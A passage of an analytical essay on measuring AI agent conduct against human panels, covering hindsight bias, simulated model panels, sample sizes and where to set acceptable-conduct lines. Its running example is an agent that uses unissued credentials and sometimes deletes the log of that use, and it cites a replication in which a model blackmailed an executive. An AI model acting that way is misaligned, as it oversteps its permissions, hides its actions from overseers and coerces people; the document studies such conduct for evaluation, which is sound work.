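In the credential case, it is uncertain even whether people would use the password more or less often than they say. If a supervisor is standing over the worker and telling her to get the job done, more people will probably use the password than say they would. If there is only a deadline, the approval rule is an instruction from authority, and people may obey it more often than they expect. The invented figures of 3% in the forecast and 12% in practice are plausible, but 12% in the forecast and 3% in practice would be plausible too.

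Forecasts may improve if forecasters feel some of the pressure that workers face. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that people overestimate how willing they will be to dance in front of an audience, and that people who have just watched a frightening film predict their reluctance better. A company could give its forecast panel a tiring, timed task before asking about the password. This might narrow the gap between forecasts and behavior, but the company would still need to watch at least some workers do the job to know whether it closes the gap.

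### The outcome effect

Judgement panels avoid this problem because their members don't have to predict anything. But panel members tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, which is called the outcome effect.

Kneer (2022), in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, told 151 Americans about a businessman who buys five cargo ships and must decide how often to have their safety systems checked. He chooses a check every six months, the second-cheapest of four plans. Some participants learned that 15 months had passed without incident, and others that a system had failed and a ship had hit a rock and spilled 40 tons of crude oil. The businessman made the same choice with the same information in both versions, but on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its reasonableness at 5.24 when all went well and 3.96 after the spill.

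Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 anaesthesia cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

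Part of the explanation is hindsight bias. Once something has happened, people see it as more likely than they would have beforehand, so they think the person responsible should have seen it coming. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and a case about a drawbridge. One group listened to a planning hearing and decided whether a city should pay an operator to watch the bridge over the winter in case of flooding. Two other groups listened to a trial with much the same evidence, but also heard that the city had hired nobody, that debris had blocked the river under the bridge, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. All the students had to use a version of the Hand formula to decide.

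According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students at the hearing would have hired the operator, but 56.9% of those at the trial thought the city should have. So most planners would have made the decision that most jurors called negligent. The students at the trial also thought a flood had been more likely than those at the hearing did. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study of professional judges in which those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than those who did not.

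This matters for AI agents because people usually investigate an agent's act after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent uses stray credentials in 120 of its 1,000 runs, and one of those uses corrupts the customer records. A panel will probably hear about that one, and the panelists may compare the unlucky agent with the many office workers they remember taking the same shortcut without harm.

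#### Error or ordinary meaning

Kneer infers from his second experiment that outcomes are part of what ordinary people mean by "reasonable", so he doesn't think the outcome effect is a mistake. In that experiment, 148 people rated Garcia's plan before they knew how it turned out, and again afterwards. Among those who then learned of the crash, the mean rating fell from 5.43 to 4.09, even though they could have kept their first answer. If he is right, jurors' concept of "reasonable" differs from the legal one, which depends only on what a person could have known at the time.

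Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, reach a different conclusion about negligence. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, they compared people who saw one outcome with people who saw both a lucky and an unlucky version. The outcome affected judgements of negligence much more among people who saw only one. Most people who can compare two equally careful drivers, only one of whom hits a child, judge them alike. Kneer and Skoczen take this as evidence that the effect is a bias which people correct once they can see that luck made the difference.

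The two findings are compatible. Someone who learns only that the ship sank may sensibly conclude that six-monthly checks were riskier than she had thought, while seeing both endings shows her that the plan was the same and only the luck differed. A company that wants to know whether its agent chose badly should leave out the outcome, because the agent chose without that information. It should include the outcome if it wants to know how angry the public will be.

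#### Remedies

Telling people to ignore the outcome seems to be a poor remedy. In one of Kamin and Rachlinski's two trial groups, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events might have gone. These instructions made no significant difference, although with about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. In Kneer's experiments, having people rate the decision beforehand didn't reduce the outcome effect at all.

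Kneer and Skoczen tried three remedies. Asking people to estimate the probability of harm before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine other outcomes. The most effective remedy was having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. But an expert's estimate may not be enough when the question is whether conduct was "reasonable". Kneer concluded from his third experiment, about a drug with a stated risk of liver damage, that hindsight about probability doesn't explain the whole effect.

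Hiding the outcome is more reliable, since people can't be influenced by something they don't know. Courts can rarely do this. A judge could split a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before hearing about the damage, but they would still know that somebody had sued. A company running its own panel can end the description at the moment the agent uses the password, much as Graber and colleagues ended their summary a few hours before the patient died. It can also mix in cases that ended well, so that panelists don't take being asked as a sign that something went wrong.

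None of this works for a famous accident, such as the one in Santa Monica where a Waymo taxi hit a child, because panel members in California may already know what happened. The best available substitute is probably to describe a similar street without naming the incident and have someone with no stake in the answer state the risk.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A panel's answer also depends on whether it has to report facts or apply a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two. In one of their tests, as summarized by the University of Toronto, participants looked at pictures of dogs. One group said whether each dog was large, badly groomed or aggressive, while another applied a rule based on those features to decide whether the dog was fit to live in an apartment. The group that reported features flagged more dogs.

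The difference remained when the researchers gave the first group more context, and for dogs that people disagreed about. People seem to apply a rule with some tolerance, so they may accept that a dog is rather large but not think it large enough to be turned away. Balagopalan and colleagues then trained machine-learning models on each set of answers. The models trained on factual answers found more violations than the people who had judged the rule itself.

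The same could easily happen with an agent. Suppose the company asks one panel, "Did the agent use a credential that nobody had issued to it?" and another, "Did the agent break the company's rules on access?" Perhaps 198 of 200 people would answer yes to the first question and 150 of 200 to the second. If the company counts every yes to the first question as a violation, it will report a higher rate of misconduct than if it had asked people directly whether the agent broke the rules.

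The factual question is still a valid one. A developer who wants a strict ban on using credentials an agent wasn't issued should count every use, even in sympathetic cases. But the developer then has to count people's uses the same way. It would be unfair to score an agent with a checklist and the office workers by their manager's opinion of whether they had really broken the rules.

### Panels of language models

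Using a language model instead of people costs even less. A researcher can prompt the model hundreds of times to answer as an ordinary person would, and treat the answers as a panel. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel has proposed a "generative reasonable person" of this kind. He gave models the materials from published studies of how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts, and the models' answers reproduced several of the human patterns. In negligence cases, for example, the answers depended more on what others do than on costs and benefits, as the answers of Jaeger's participants had. Arbel suggests that judges could use such a panel to check their own intuitions.

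In the Duke University study *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco compared 26 models with 500 people. They used the thirteen legal questions Tobia wrote in 2018 and added twelve, such as how long a traffic stop should take and for how many hours a 12-year-old can be left alone. They asked about half of the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

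The models' answers roughly matched people's average answers. But they varied much less than people's answers, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour the government and corporations, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call for more systematic research before anyone relies on these differences. If that research confirms them, a simulated panel would be a questionable substitute for a jury when a customer sues a company.

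Close agreement on the old questions may also overstate how well a model predicts people's answers. Tobia's questions and results have been public for years, so some models may have learned the answers from his article. The twelve new questions better test whether a model can predict what people will say about a situation nobody has studied.

#### What simulated panels miss

The lack of variety is a serious problem for a panel meant to show how many people do something unusual. In the credential case, the typical office worker asks permission. If a model gives that typical answer every time, the panel will show nobody using the password, although 24 of the 200 workers did.

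Groups of models show the same tendency. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known experiment on fairness in which people agree on how to divide income before they know whether they will be rich or poor. Human groups most often chose to maximise total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off. Groups of AI agents chose that rule much more often than the human groups did. The agents' judgements also changed with the underlying model and with the language in which the researchers described each agent's character. A company using such agents to gauge public opinion could therefore get a different result by switching supplier or translating the prompt.

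Deck and colleagues also report how well models have reproduced earlier research. In one project on 133 marketing results, models reproduced 76% of main effects (does a deadline matter?) and 68% of interactions (does a deadline matter more when the manager is away?). In another, on 156 experiments in psychology and management, models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. Judging an agent often depends on interactions, because the question is what people would do with a particular combination of deadline, tools and manager.

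A model that reproduces people's answers may not reproduce their conduct. Models learn largely from what people write, so a model asked about the phone request might estimate that about 28% of people would comply, which is the share who said they would, although 97% did. It would probably get Milgram's result right because it is famous. A fair test would need a new experiment on conduct whose results aren't in any model's training data.

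Running the simulation more times doesn't bring its results closer to what people do. Suppose a model puts the rate of credential use at 3% when the true human rate is 12%. With 200 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 runs it is about 0.1. The larger simulation estimates the model's rate more precisely, but that rate is still nine points below the human one.

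#### Judging a model by a panel of models

Using such a panel to judge an AI agent is circular. In the 2026 repeat of the blackmail experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always blackmailed the executive, while the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never did. If each simulated panel member did what its underlying model does, blackmail would look normal with a panel built on DeepSeek V3.2 and extremely rare with one built on GPT-5.5, regardless of what people would do.

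The model is asked to answer as an office worker, not to say what it would do itself, so it may answer well even if it behaves differently as an agent. We can only find out by comparing its answers with those of real office workers, which the simulated panel was meant to make unnecessary.

The agent and the panel may also make the same mistakes, because developers train many models on overlapping web text and in similar ways. If an agent treats an off-limits password as fair to use, a panel of similar models may do the same. The mistake will then look like ordinary human conduct, and the people who need to know about it may not be warned.

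Simulated panels are still useful for preparing a human one. A company could try out twenty versions of its questionnaire on a model in an afternoon, find the ambiguous wording, and pay 200 people to answer the best version. It could also use a model to suggest which details of the situation to vary. If the suggestions are bad, the company loses some money but doesn't reach a false verdict about its agent.

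### What each panel can support

To say publicly that its agent misuses credentials no more often than its staff do, the company needs evidence from a conduct panel or records of real work. The staff and the agent must have faced comparable pressure, and the company should say how many people suspected a test. Suspicion can be hard to avoid. In Bostyn's mouse experiment, the students were on average 55% sure that no shock would come, although accounting for their doubts didn't change the results.

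If the company has only asked its staff what they would do, and 97% say they would leave the password alone, it can claim that people who think calmly about the situation recognise a better option and that an agent could be expected to find it too. The answers wouldn't show that 97% would take that option at five o'clock with the manager out of reach. Where a supervisor pushes people towards the shortcut, the share who say they would give in is best treated as a minimum. If 6% say they would, the true rate is probably higher, so the company can't call an agent that gives in 8% of the time worse than people.

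A judgement panel can support the claim that people find the agent's act unacceptable, whether or not they would have done the same themselves. For this purpose, the panel should be told what the agent knew but not how things turned out, and it should answer the question the company cares about. Its verdict is particularly useful when staging the event would be unethical, as with a car approaching a child.

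## How much people differ, and where to draw the line

Any panel of people will give a range of answers, and someone has to decide where in that range acceptable conduct ends. AI researchers face an easier version of this problem when they measure human baselines, because most tasks have a right answer and people differ only in how often they find it. They still often do it badly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 baselines using a checklist based on their recommendations for designing, running and reporting such studies. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and models, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

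Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports introducing tests that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human result, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues then ran their own tests to see how much such details matter. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then saw the question, they answered 67% of questions correctly. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81% correctly. Of 20 models, 13 beat the lower score but only 6 beat the higher one, so 7 of them could count as better or worse than people depending on a detail that most reports leave out.

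*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform, what their results were, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison.

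A company that runs a conduct panel should report all of this too, but two practices from ability testing don't carry over. Researchers who measure ability want people at their best and may pay them extra for right answers, whereas a conduct panel needs people under the same pressures as the agent. Researchers also remove inattentive participants. Kang and colleagues excluded anyone who failed more than two of eight attention checks, which makes sense in a test of vision. But if the company with the migration job removed every office worker who skimmed the brief and missed the approval rule, it would lose some of the carelessness it wants to measure. It could publish its results with and without those workers.

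### What 200 people can show

In the credential case, 24 of 200 workers used the stray password. The quick calculation given earlier put the true rate among such workers between 7% and 17%. A better method is to find every true rate p that could plausibly have produced a result of 12%, meaning every p for which

|0.12 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200)

This gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%, which is wide enough to make close cases hard to decide. Suppose the company knows from many thousands of runs that its agent uses the credential 15% of the time. If the workers' true rate is 12%, the company would need a panel of about 1,050 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is worse.

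These figures assume that the workers are independent of each other, but people in the same office pick up the same habits. Suppose the 200 workers come from ten offices of 20 people each, and that the correlation between colleagues' choices is 0.1. The panel is then only as informative as a smaller number of unconnected people:

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 69

The interval widens to about 6% to 22%. Adding more people from the same offices would help much less than adding more offices.

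Recruiting through friends and colleagues creates a similar problem. *PICon* (2026) tests whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent. Its researchers recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in others they know, and stopped once the human scores had stabilised. This suggests that adding more people of the same kind wouldn't change the scores much, but people outside those social circles might score differently. The researchers acknowledged that their sample may not be representative.

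Very small panels can make opinion look more united than it is. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with people on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend or stay calm. Ten people chose the better of two actions in each dilemma, and the paper counted agreement among eight or more as a consensus. If the public is evenly split on a dilemma, at least eight out of ten people will still agree 11% of the time by chance. Even if all ten agree, 26% of the public could still prefer the other action. This sampling error matters less when researchers average over thousands of dilemmas to compare models, as the paper did, but ten people are far too few to judge one agent's act.

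### Rare and serious acts

The worst acts are usually rare, and we learn least about rare acts from a panel. If the true rate of an act is p, the probability that none of n people does it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When nobody on the panel does it, the highest rate we can't rule out is the value of p that makes this probability 5%.

| People on the panel, none of whom does it | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
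| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If someone finally ran the blackmail experiment with 30 temporary workers and none of them threatened the executive, the true rate of blackmail among people could still be almost one in ten. The newest models in the 2026 replication blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, so showing that people blackmail as rarely would take about 300 workers, with none of them resorting to blackmail.

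A company can run its agent far more often than it can hire people. Suppose that in ten of 10,000 runs of the migration job, or 0.1%, the agent uses the credential and then deletes the log that recorded its use. None of the 200 workers deletes the log. Even if one worker in 1,000 would delete it, there is an 82% chance that a panel of 200 would include no such worker. The workers' true rate could be anywhere from zero to fifteen times the agent's.

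Records of real work cover many more people than any experiment could. A large employer may know how many of its staff it has disciplined for deleting logs, though this counts only those it caught. The company could also measure milder acts that more people commit, such as opening the log file without a reason, but it would have to show that these predict the serious one. If neither is possible, the panel can't set the standard for such an act, and the company is better off forbidding it, as it would presumably want to anyway.

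### The police chase in *Scott v. Harris*

A larger panel makes the percentage more precise, but it doesn't reduce disagreement. In 2001, police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding, and he fled. After several minutes, Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed Harris's car, which crashed and left him paralysed from the neck down. Harris sued, arguing that the force was unreasonable. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ended the case without a jury trial. Eight of the nine justices relied on a police video of the chase and held that no reasonable jury could have believed Harris's version of events. The Court put the video on its website so that the public could judge it.

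Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans and asked them to answer as if they were on the jury. About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car, and 74% thought he was more at fault than the police. Respondents were much more divided on whether the police should have chased him at all, with 45% saying the chase wasn't worth the danger to the public.

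Some groups were more likely to dissent than others. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement that the force was justified, white participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51, almost exactly the midpoint. Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that over 80% of people like a wealthy, very conservative white man from Arizona would find the force justified, while 65% of people like a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania on a modest income would not.

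These imagined people come from opposite ends of the range, so they make the country look more divided than it was. All the traits in the model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in answers to the question about force, so most disagreement was between people with similar traits. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise, because the groups differed mostly in the directions that Kahan and colleagues had predicted from each group's values and likely experience of the police. They did so even though all the participants had watched the same video and read the same list of agreed facts.

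Kahan and colleagues accept that broad agreement is necessary before a court takes a case away from a jury, but they don't think it is enough. When members of a minority share an identity and a set of experiences, a court that calls their view unreasonable tells them that their understanding doesn't count. Kahan and colleagues suggest that the Court could have reached the same result on other grounds, such as the need for consistent verdicts or the effect on policing.

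This argument must have limits, because people who routinely borrow passwords are an identifiable group too. The minority in the chase study had a claim to attention because many of them had reason to know something about police conduct that others did not. A group that differs only because it benefits from the shortcut has a much weaker claim.

Suppose the company's judgement panel, in which 90 of 200 people accepted the agent's use of the credential, was half sales staff and half security staff. Say 70 of the 100 sales staff approved, but only 20 of the 100 security staff did. The overall figure of 45% then describes neither group, and it depends on whom the company invited. If the panel had been 160 sales staff and 40 security staff, with the same approval rate in each group, 60% would have approved. Inviting 20,000 people in the same proportions would give about the same result.

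### Doctors who review the same care

Experts may agree with each other more than the public does. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 accident reports and agreed about whether the care was appropriate more than chance would explain. But reviewers can agree more than chance would explain and still disagree about many individual cases.

Other studies found much less agreement. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 doctors rated how preventable 480 deaths had been, with four ratings per death. The reliability of a single doctor's rating was 0.14, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. This was partly because the doctors mostly agreed that the deaths were unavoidable, giving four out of five ratings as zero, which left few exceptions to find. But it also means that one doctor's opinion was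 a very poor guide to which deaths were the exceptions. Averaging four ratings raised the reliability to 0.68.

How much reviewers agree also depends on what they have to decide. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the records of dead patients twice. The two reviews agreed well on whether the patient's care had caused harm, but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. A panel judging an AI agent may likewise agree more on the facts than on the verdict.

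Experts also tend to mistake their own habits for the standard. In the earlier Iowa surveys, cited by Graber and colleagues, 64% of community doctors with unorthodox views thought those views were mainstream. Your own choice is some evidence of what others would do, but these doctors gave it far too much weight. If the 24 workers who used the credential are like them, about 15 would say most of their colleagues would have done the same.

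### Four places to draw the line

Suppose the company has a good estimate of what people do. It still has to choose how an agent must compare with them.

The simplest line is **majority practice**, which requires the agent to do what most people do. Of the 200 workers, 130 asked permission, so using the credential counts as wrong. But 46 workers reported that they couldn't finish on time, and that counts as wrong too, because most people didn't do it. Honestly admitting failure is hardly misconduct, so this line is a poor test of what the agent should do.

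A more lenient line accepts anything that a **tolerated minority** would do. *Customary Standard of Care* says that the custom standard in malpractice law has come with substantial tolerance for the views of a "respectable minority". If the company tolerates anything that at least 10% of people do, the agent's act passes at 12%. But the interval of 8% to 17% includes 10%, so the panel hasn't really settled whether the act passes.

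A minority's size alone is also a poor test of whether its view deserves respect. In the case of the woman who died from a perforated ulcer, 2 of the 18 community doctors, or 11%, rated the care acceptable, so a 10% line would have excused her doctor. One of the two rated the care excellent and would have recommended a psychiatrist to manage her pain. Graber and colleagues suggest that these two might have committed malpractice if she had been their patient. As under the *Bolam* test, the 24 workers would need defensible reasons before the company counted them as a school of thought.

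A **high percentile** compares the agent with individual people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would rate a model's abilities by the percentage of people it outperforms. It adds that a model's propensities can also be understood relative to a human baseline. But a percentile requires a score for each person, and the company watched each worker only once.

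Suppose the same 200 people each do ten jobs. Of these people, 150 never use a stray credential, 30 do so in two of their jobs, and 20 do so in nine. That makes 240 uses in 2,000 jobs, which is still 12%. An agent with a rate of 12% matches the average but does worse than three-quarters of the workers. To match the best tenth, it would have to never use a stray credential.

Such a ranking treats each person's conduct as fairly stable, but it may not be. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, pointed out in its 2025 consultation response, also titled *Automated vehicles*, that even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses. Some of the 150 workers with clean records might have slipped on an eleventh job. The charity wants the careful driver's standard to be the minimum for machines, partly because machines should perform more consistently.

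The last option is to set the limit **between the average and the ideal**, where ordinary people tend to place what is reasonable. If the average is 12% and the ideal is zero, the midpoint is 6%. For delays before a criminal trial, Tobia's participants moved 60% or 74% of the way to the ideal, which here would lower the limit to 4.8% or 3.1%. But the proportions varied so much between his questions that we can't simply apply them to passwords.

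Here is how two agents would fare, one that uses the credential in 4% of its runs and one that uses it in 10%.

| Line | Agent with a 4% rate | Agent with a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority practice | Every use is a fault | Every use is a fault |
| Minority of at least 10% tolerated | Passes | Passes |
| As good as the best tenth of workers | Fails | Fails |
| Midpoint between average and ideal (6%) | Passes | Fails |

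Adjusting a line slightly can matter as much as choosing a different one. The panel found that 88% of workers left the credential alone. If the company requires 80% agreement for a clear norm, the agent broke one, but if it requires 90%, no clear norm existed.

The lines suit different kinds of conduct. Tolerating what a minority would do makes sense when competent people have thought about a problem and still disagree, as doctors sometimes do about treatment. A percentile works well for things people do often and to varying degrees, such as leaving room for cyclists when they drive. A point between the average and the ideal sets an allowance for lapses over many runs, but a customer can't use it to judge whether the agent acted wrongly in the run that damaged her records. Majority practice is the hardest to defend as a general rule, because it penalises people who are more careful or more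 honest than most.

### Whose conduct and whose judgement

The verdict can depend on which population the company chooses as well as where it draws the line. Suppose the company gives the migration job to 200 database administrators and only 4 (2%) use the credential. Under the line that accepts an act if at least 10% of people do it, the agent's act passes if the company compares it with what office workers did, but fails if the company compares it with what administrators did.

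The best reason to ask the public is that agents affect people who never chose to deal with them, and those people have a say in what risks others may impose. Juries rest on a similar idea. For tests of ability, Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, so that the baseline reflects the range of human performance. If a sample like that were used to judge conduct, it would include many people who have never handled a customer database and don't know what damage a careless migration can do.

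Members of the profession do know, and they also know which precautions are practical. But they may judge their own profession leniently. The doctors in *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* preferred to be judged by custom, and members of a profession with lax customs would have even more reason to prefer this.

The **people affected**, here the customers whose records the agent handles, have the most to lose. They may notice harms that neither the public nor the administrators would think of, much as people with experience of the police saw the chase differently. But the manager's lost time and the missed deadline don't directly affect customers, so they may demand precautions that they would reject if they knew how much time and delay those involved. Customers can judge what the agent did, but they can't form a conduct panel because they don't do migrations.

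For this reason, the company could sensibly use more than one population. It should watch its staff to find out whether replacing them with an agent would make things worse. It should ask its customers whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and tell them what the precautions cost. If the customers object to a shortcut that the staff routinely take, the staff's conduct needs to change as well.

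The company should make these choices before it sees any results. Four lines and three populations give up to twelve possible verdicts, and a developer that can choose among them afterwards will usually find a favorable one. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they committed to this in advance. A company could make a similar commitment by publishing its line, its population and the size of its panel before testing any workers.

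### What a divided panel can tell us

Someone who favours panels can reply that disagreement is itself a finding. If 45% of people accept what the agent did, perhaps nobody should be punished for it. Punishment is easiest to justify when the offender could have known that the act was wrong, and a developer can't easily know this when informed people are split almost evenly. On this view, the company can reserve blame for acts that nearly everyone rejects and accept that decent people differ about the rest, so it doesn't need to find the exact line.

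This argument about blame holds only if the disagreement is real. Some of it may come from people who misread the question or answered in a hurry. In Kang and colleagues' image tests, people agreed unanimously on 22% of questions after a glimpse, and on 45% when they knew the question and could take their time. A company with a divided panel should give people the full situation and enough time, and ask some of them again a week later. If the split shrinks, much of it was confusion, but if it persists and matches differences in their jobs or experiences, as opinion about the police chase did, it probably reflects a real difference in judgement.

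Even if people really are divided, that doesn't mean the agent should keep using the credential. The 45% who accept the shortcut would probably also accept an agent that asked permission, and so would most of the other 55%. When people are split over one act but nearly all accept an alternative, a developer can train the agent to choose the alternative without blaming anyone for past behavior.

Deciding what an agent should do is harder when every option has opponents. People divide over such cases, but models tend not to. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that when people were split about evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. One side of a human disagreement therefore prevails in almost every deployment, and switching to another developer's model seldom changes that. Taubenfeld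 and colleagues don't suggest that models should copy the human split. For conduct, that would be a strange goal, because an agent that used stray credentials in exactly 12% of its runs would reproduce the workers' lapses along with their variety. A developer could instead have the agent ask the person it works for to choose, so that customers and companies who disagree can each get the answer they prefer.

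## Whether people want one standard for humans and machines

A company that judges its agent by a human panel assumes that people will accept from an agent whatever they accept from an office worker. Psychologists test this by writing two versions of a story that differ only in whether a person or a machine acts, and showing each version to a different group of people.

People could treat machines differently in several ways that are easy to confuse. They may expect a machine to choose a different act in the same situation, in which case the company learns little by watching its workers. They may blame a machine more or less than a person for the same act. If that is the only difference, the workers' conduct is still a guide to what the agent should do, but a judgement panel has to be told that an agent did it. Or they may demand that a machine go wrong less often, in which case the workers'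 12% is only a starting point for setting a lower limit.

### What people expect a machine to do

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported the first direct comparison, from two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the scenario, a train in a coal mine has lost its brakes and steering, and the four miners aboard will die when it hits a wall. Either a repairman or a "state-of-the-art repair robot", depending on the version, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead.

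Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a Chinese study that reviews this work, far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when the robot chose it. They also blamed the repairman much more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either. If these findings are right, a panel of repairmen would be a poor guide for a robot, because people would excuse the repairmen for doing nothing but not the robot.

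Later studies found smaller effects. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, asked 200 people the same questions and found a slight effect in the same direction that could easily be chance. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine train scenario to 1,002 American adults and added two versions that mention the engineers behind the robot.

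| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, described as programmed by company engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Permissibility ratings were the same for the repairman and the plain robot. The robot scored 5.6 points higher on what each should do, but with about 250 people in each group the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −2 to +13 points. A modest version of the 2015 result is therefore still possible. Malle's own group has also moved toward the view that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in these dilemmas. Chen and Xie report that the group reached this conclusion in 2025, after thirteen studies, and that it located the distinctive difference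 in blame, since people blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing.

Trolley problems may not show whether people hold humans and machines to different standards, because most people favour saving the larger number whoever is at the switch. Differences appear in other dilemmas. Chen and Xie cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on sharing out scarce resources, in which people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people, and a web survey of about 19,000, on whom to rescue after an accident. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people judged human lifeguards no more harshly for one choice than for the other.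 It also reports that people accept forced medication when a human decides on it but not when a machine does, though they let both human and machine nurses disobey orders that would violate a patient's autonomy.

So people don't only want machines to save the most lives, and they don't object to every decision a machine makes. The company can't predict from this research whether people expect an agent to treat a stray password differently than a colleague would, but it can find out with an inexpensive survey that asks half of a panel what a colleague should do on finding the password and the other half what an agent should do. If similar shares of both halves say "ask the manager", the workers' conduct is relevant to the agent's.

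### When the programmers come into view

Mentioning the engineers changed people's answers more than replacing the repairman with a robot did. The share who thought the train should be diverted was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain one, and 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the plain robot. The evidence for a difference between the programmed robot and the repairman is weaker. The share who thought diverting the train was permissible was 9.3 points lower for the programmed robot, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the share who thought the train should be diverted was only 4.8 points lower, which could well be due to chance.

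Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may forgive a terrible choice made in an emergency but object when someone with plenty of time to think makes it a standing rule. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. The first explanation resembles the earlier point about volume, that a choice that is tolerable once looks different when it applies to a million runs.

This matters for AI agents because a lawsuit over one would usually draw attention to the developer or the company that deployed it. An experiment that describes only "an AI agent" may therefore find that people hold humans and machines to a single standard when they would not do so in court. The engineers in the story might also differ from the developers of language models, who mostly train a model on data instead of writing its rules. Chen and Xie didn't say which kind of programming they meant, and people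 may judge a trained tendency less strictly than a written instruction.

### Blame for the same act

Hidalgo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, randomly assigning 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine in dozens of matched scenarios, with 150 to 200 people per condition. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo gives the examples of an excavator that accidentally digs up a grave and an alert system that fails to warn a town of a tsunami. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each act was.

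People judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents, especially when somebody got hurt, but judged humans more harshly for unfairness, such as biased hiring. A statistical model of all the ratings suggested a common cause, which Hidalgo sums up as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". In the model, the wrongness of a machine's action rose almost entirely with harm, while the wrongness of a human's action rose with harm multiplied by intention.

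Suppose an act scores 8 out of 10 for harm. For a person, that score is multiplied by a score for intention, which gives 8 if the act was an accident (intention 1) and 72 if it was deliberate (intention 9). A machine's score depends on harm alone in both cases. The person therefore gets more leniency than the machine for the accident and less for the deliberate act.

On this model, people would probably judge an office worker who uses a stray password more harshly than an agent that does the same, because the worker acts deliberately. If each corrupted some records by accident, people would judge the agent more harshly. A judgement panel that heard only about human workers could therefore lead the company to overestimate how harshly people would judge the agent for using the password, and to underestimate it for the accident.

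Hidalgo and colleagues don't present the rule as universal. The same people also supplied all three ratings, so some may have rated an act as more intentional because they had already decided it was wrong. But other work is consistent with the rule. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments. When the story described a robot as if it had a mind, people held it more responsible if its act turned out badly, but they didn't think the act was any more intentional.

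#### Two drivers in one car

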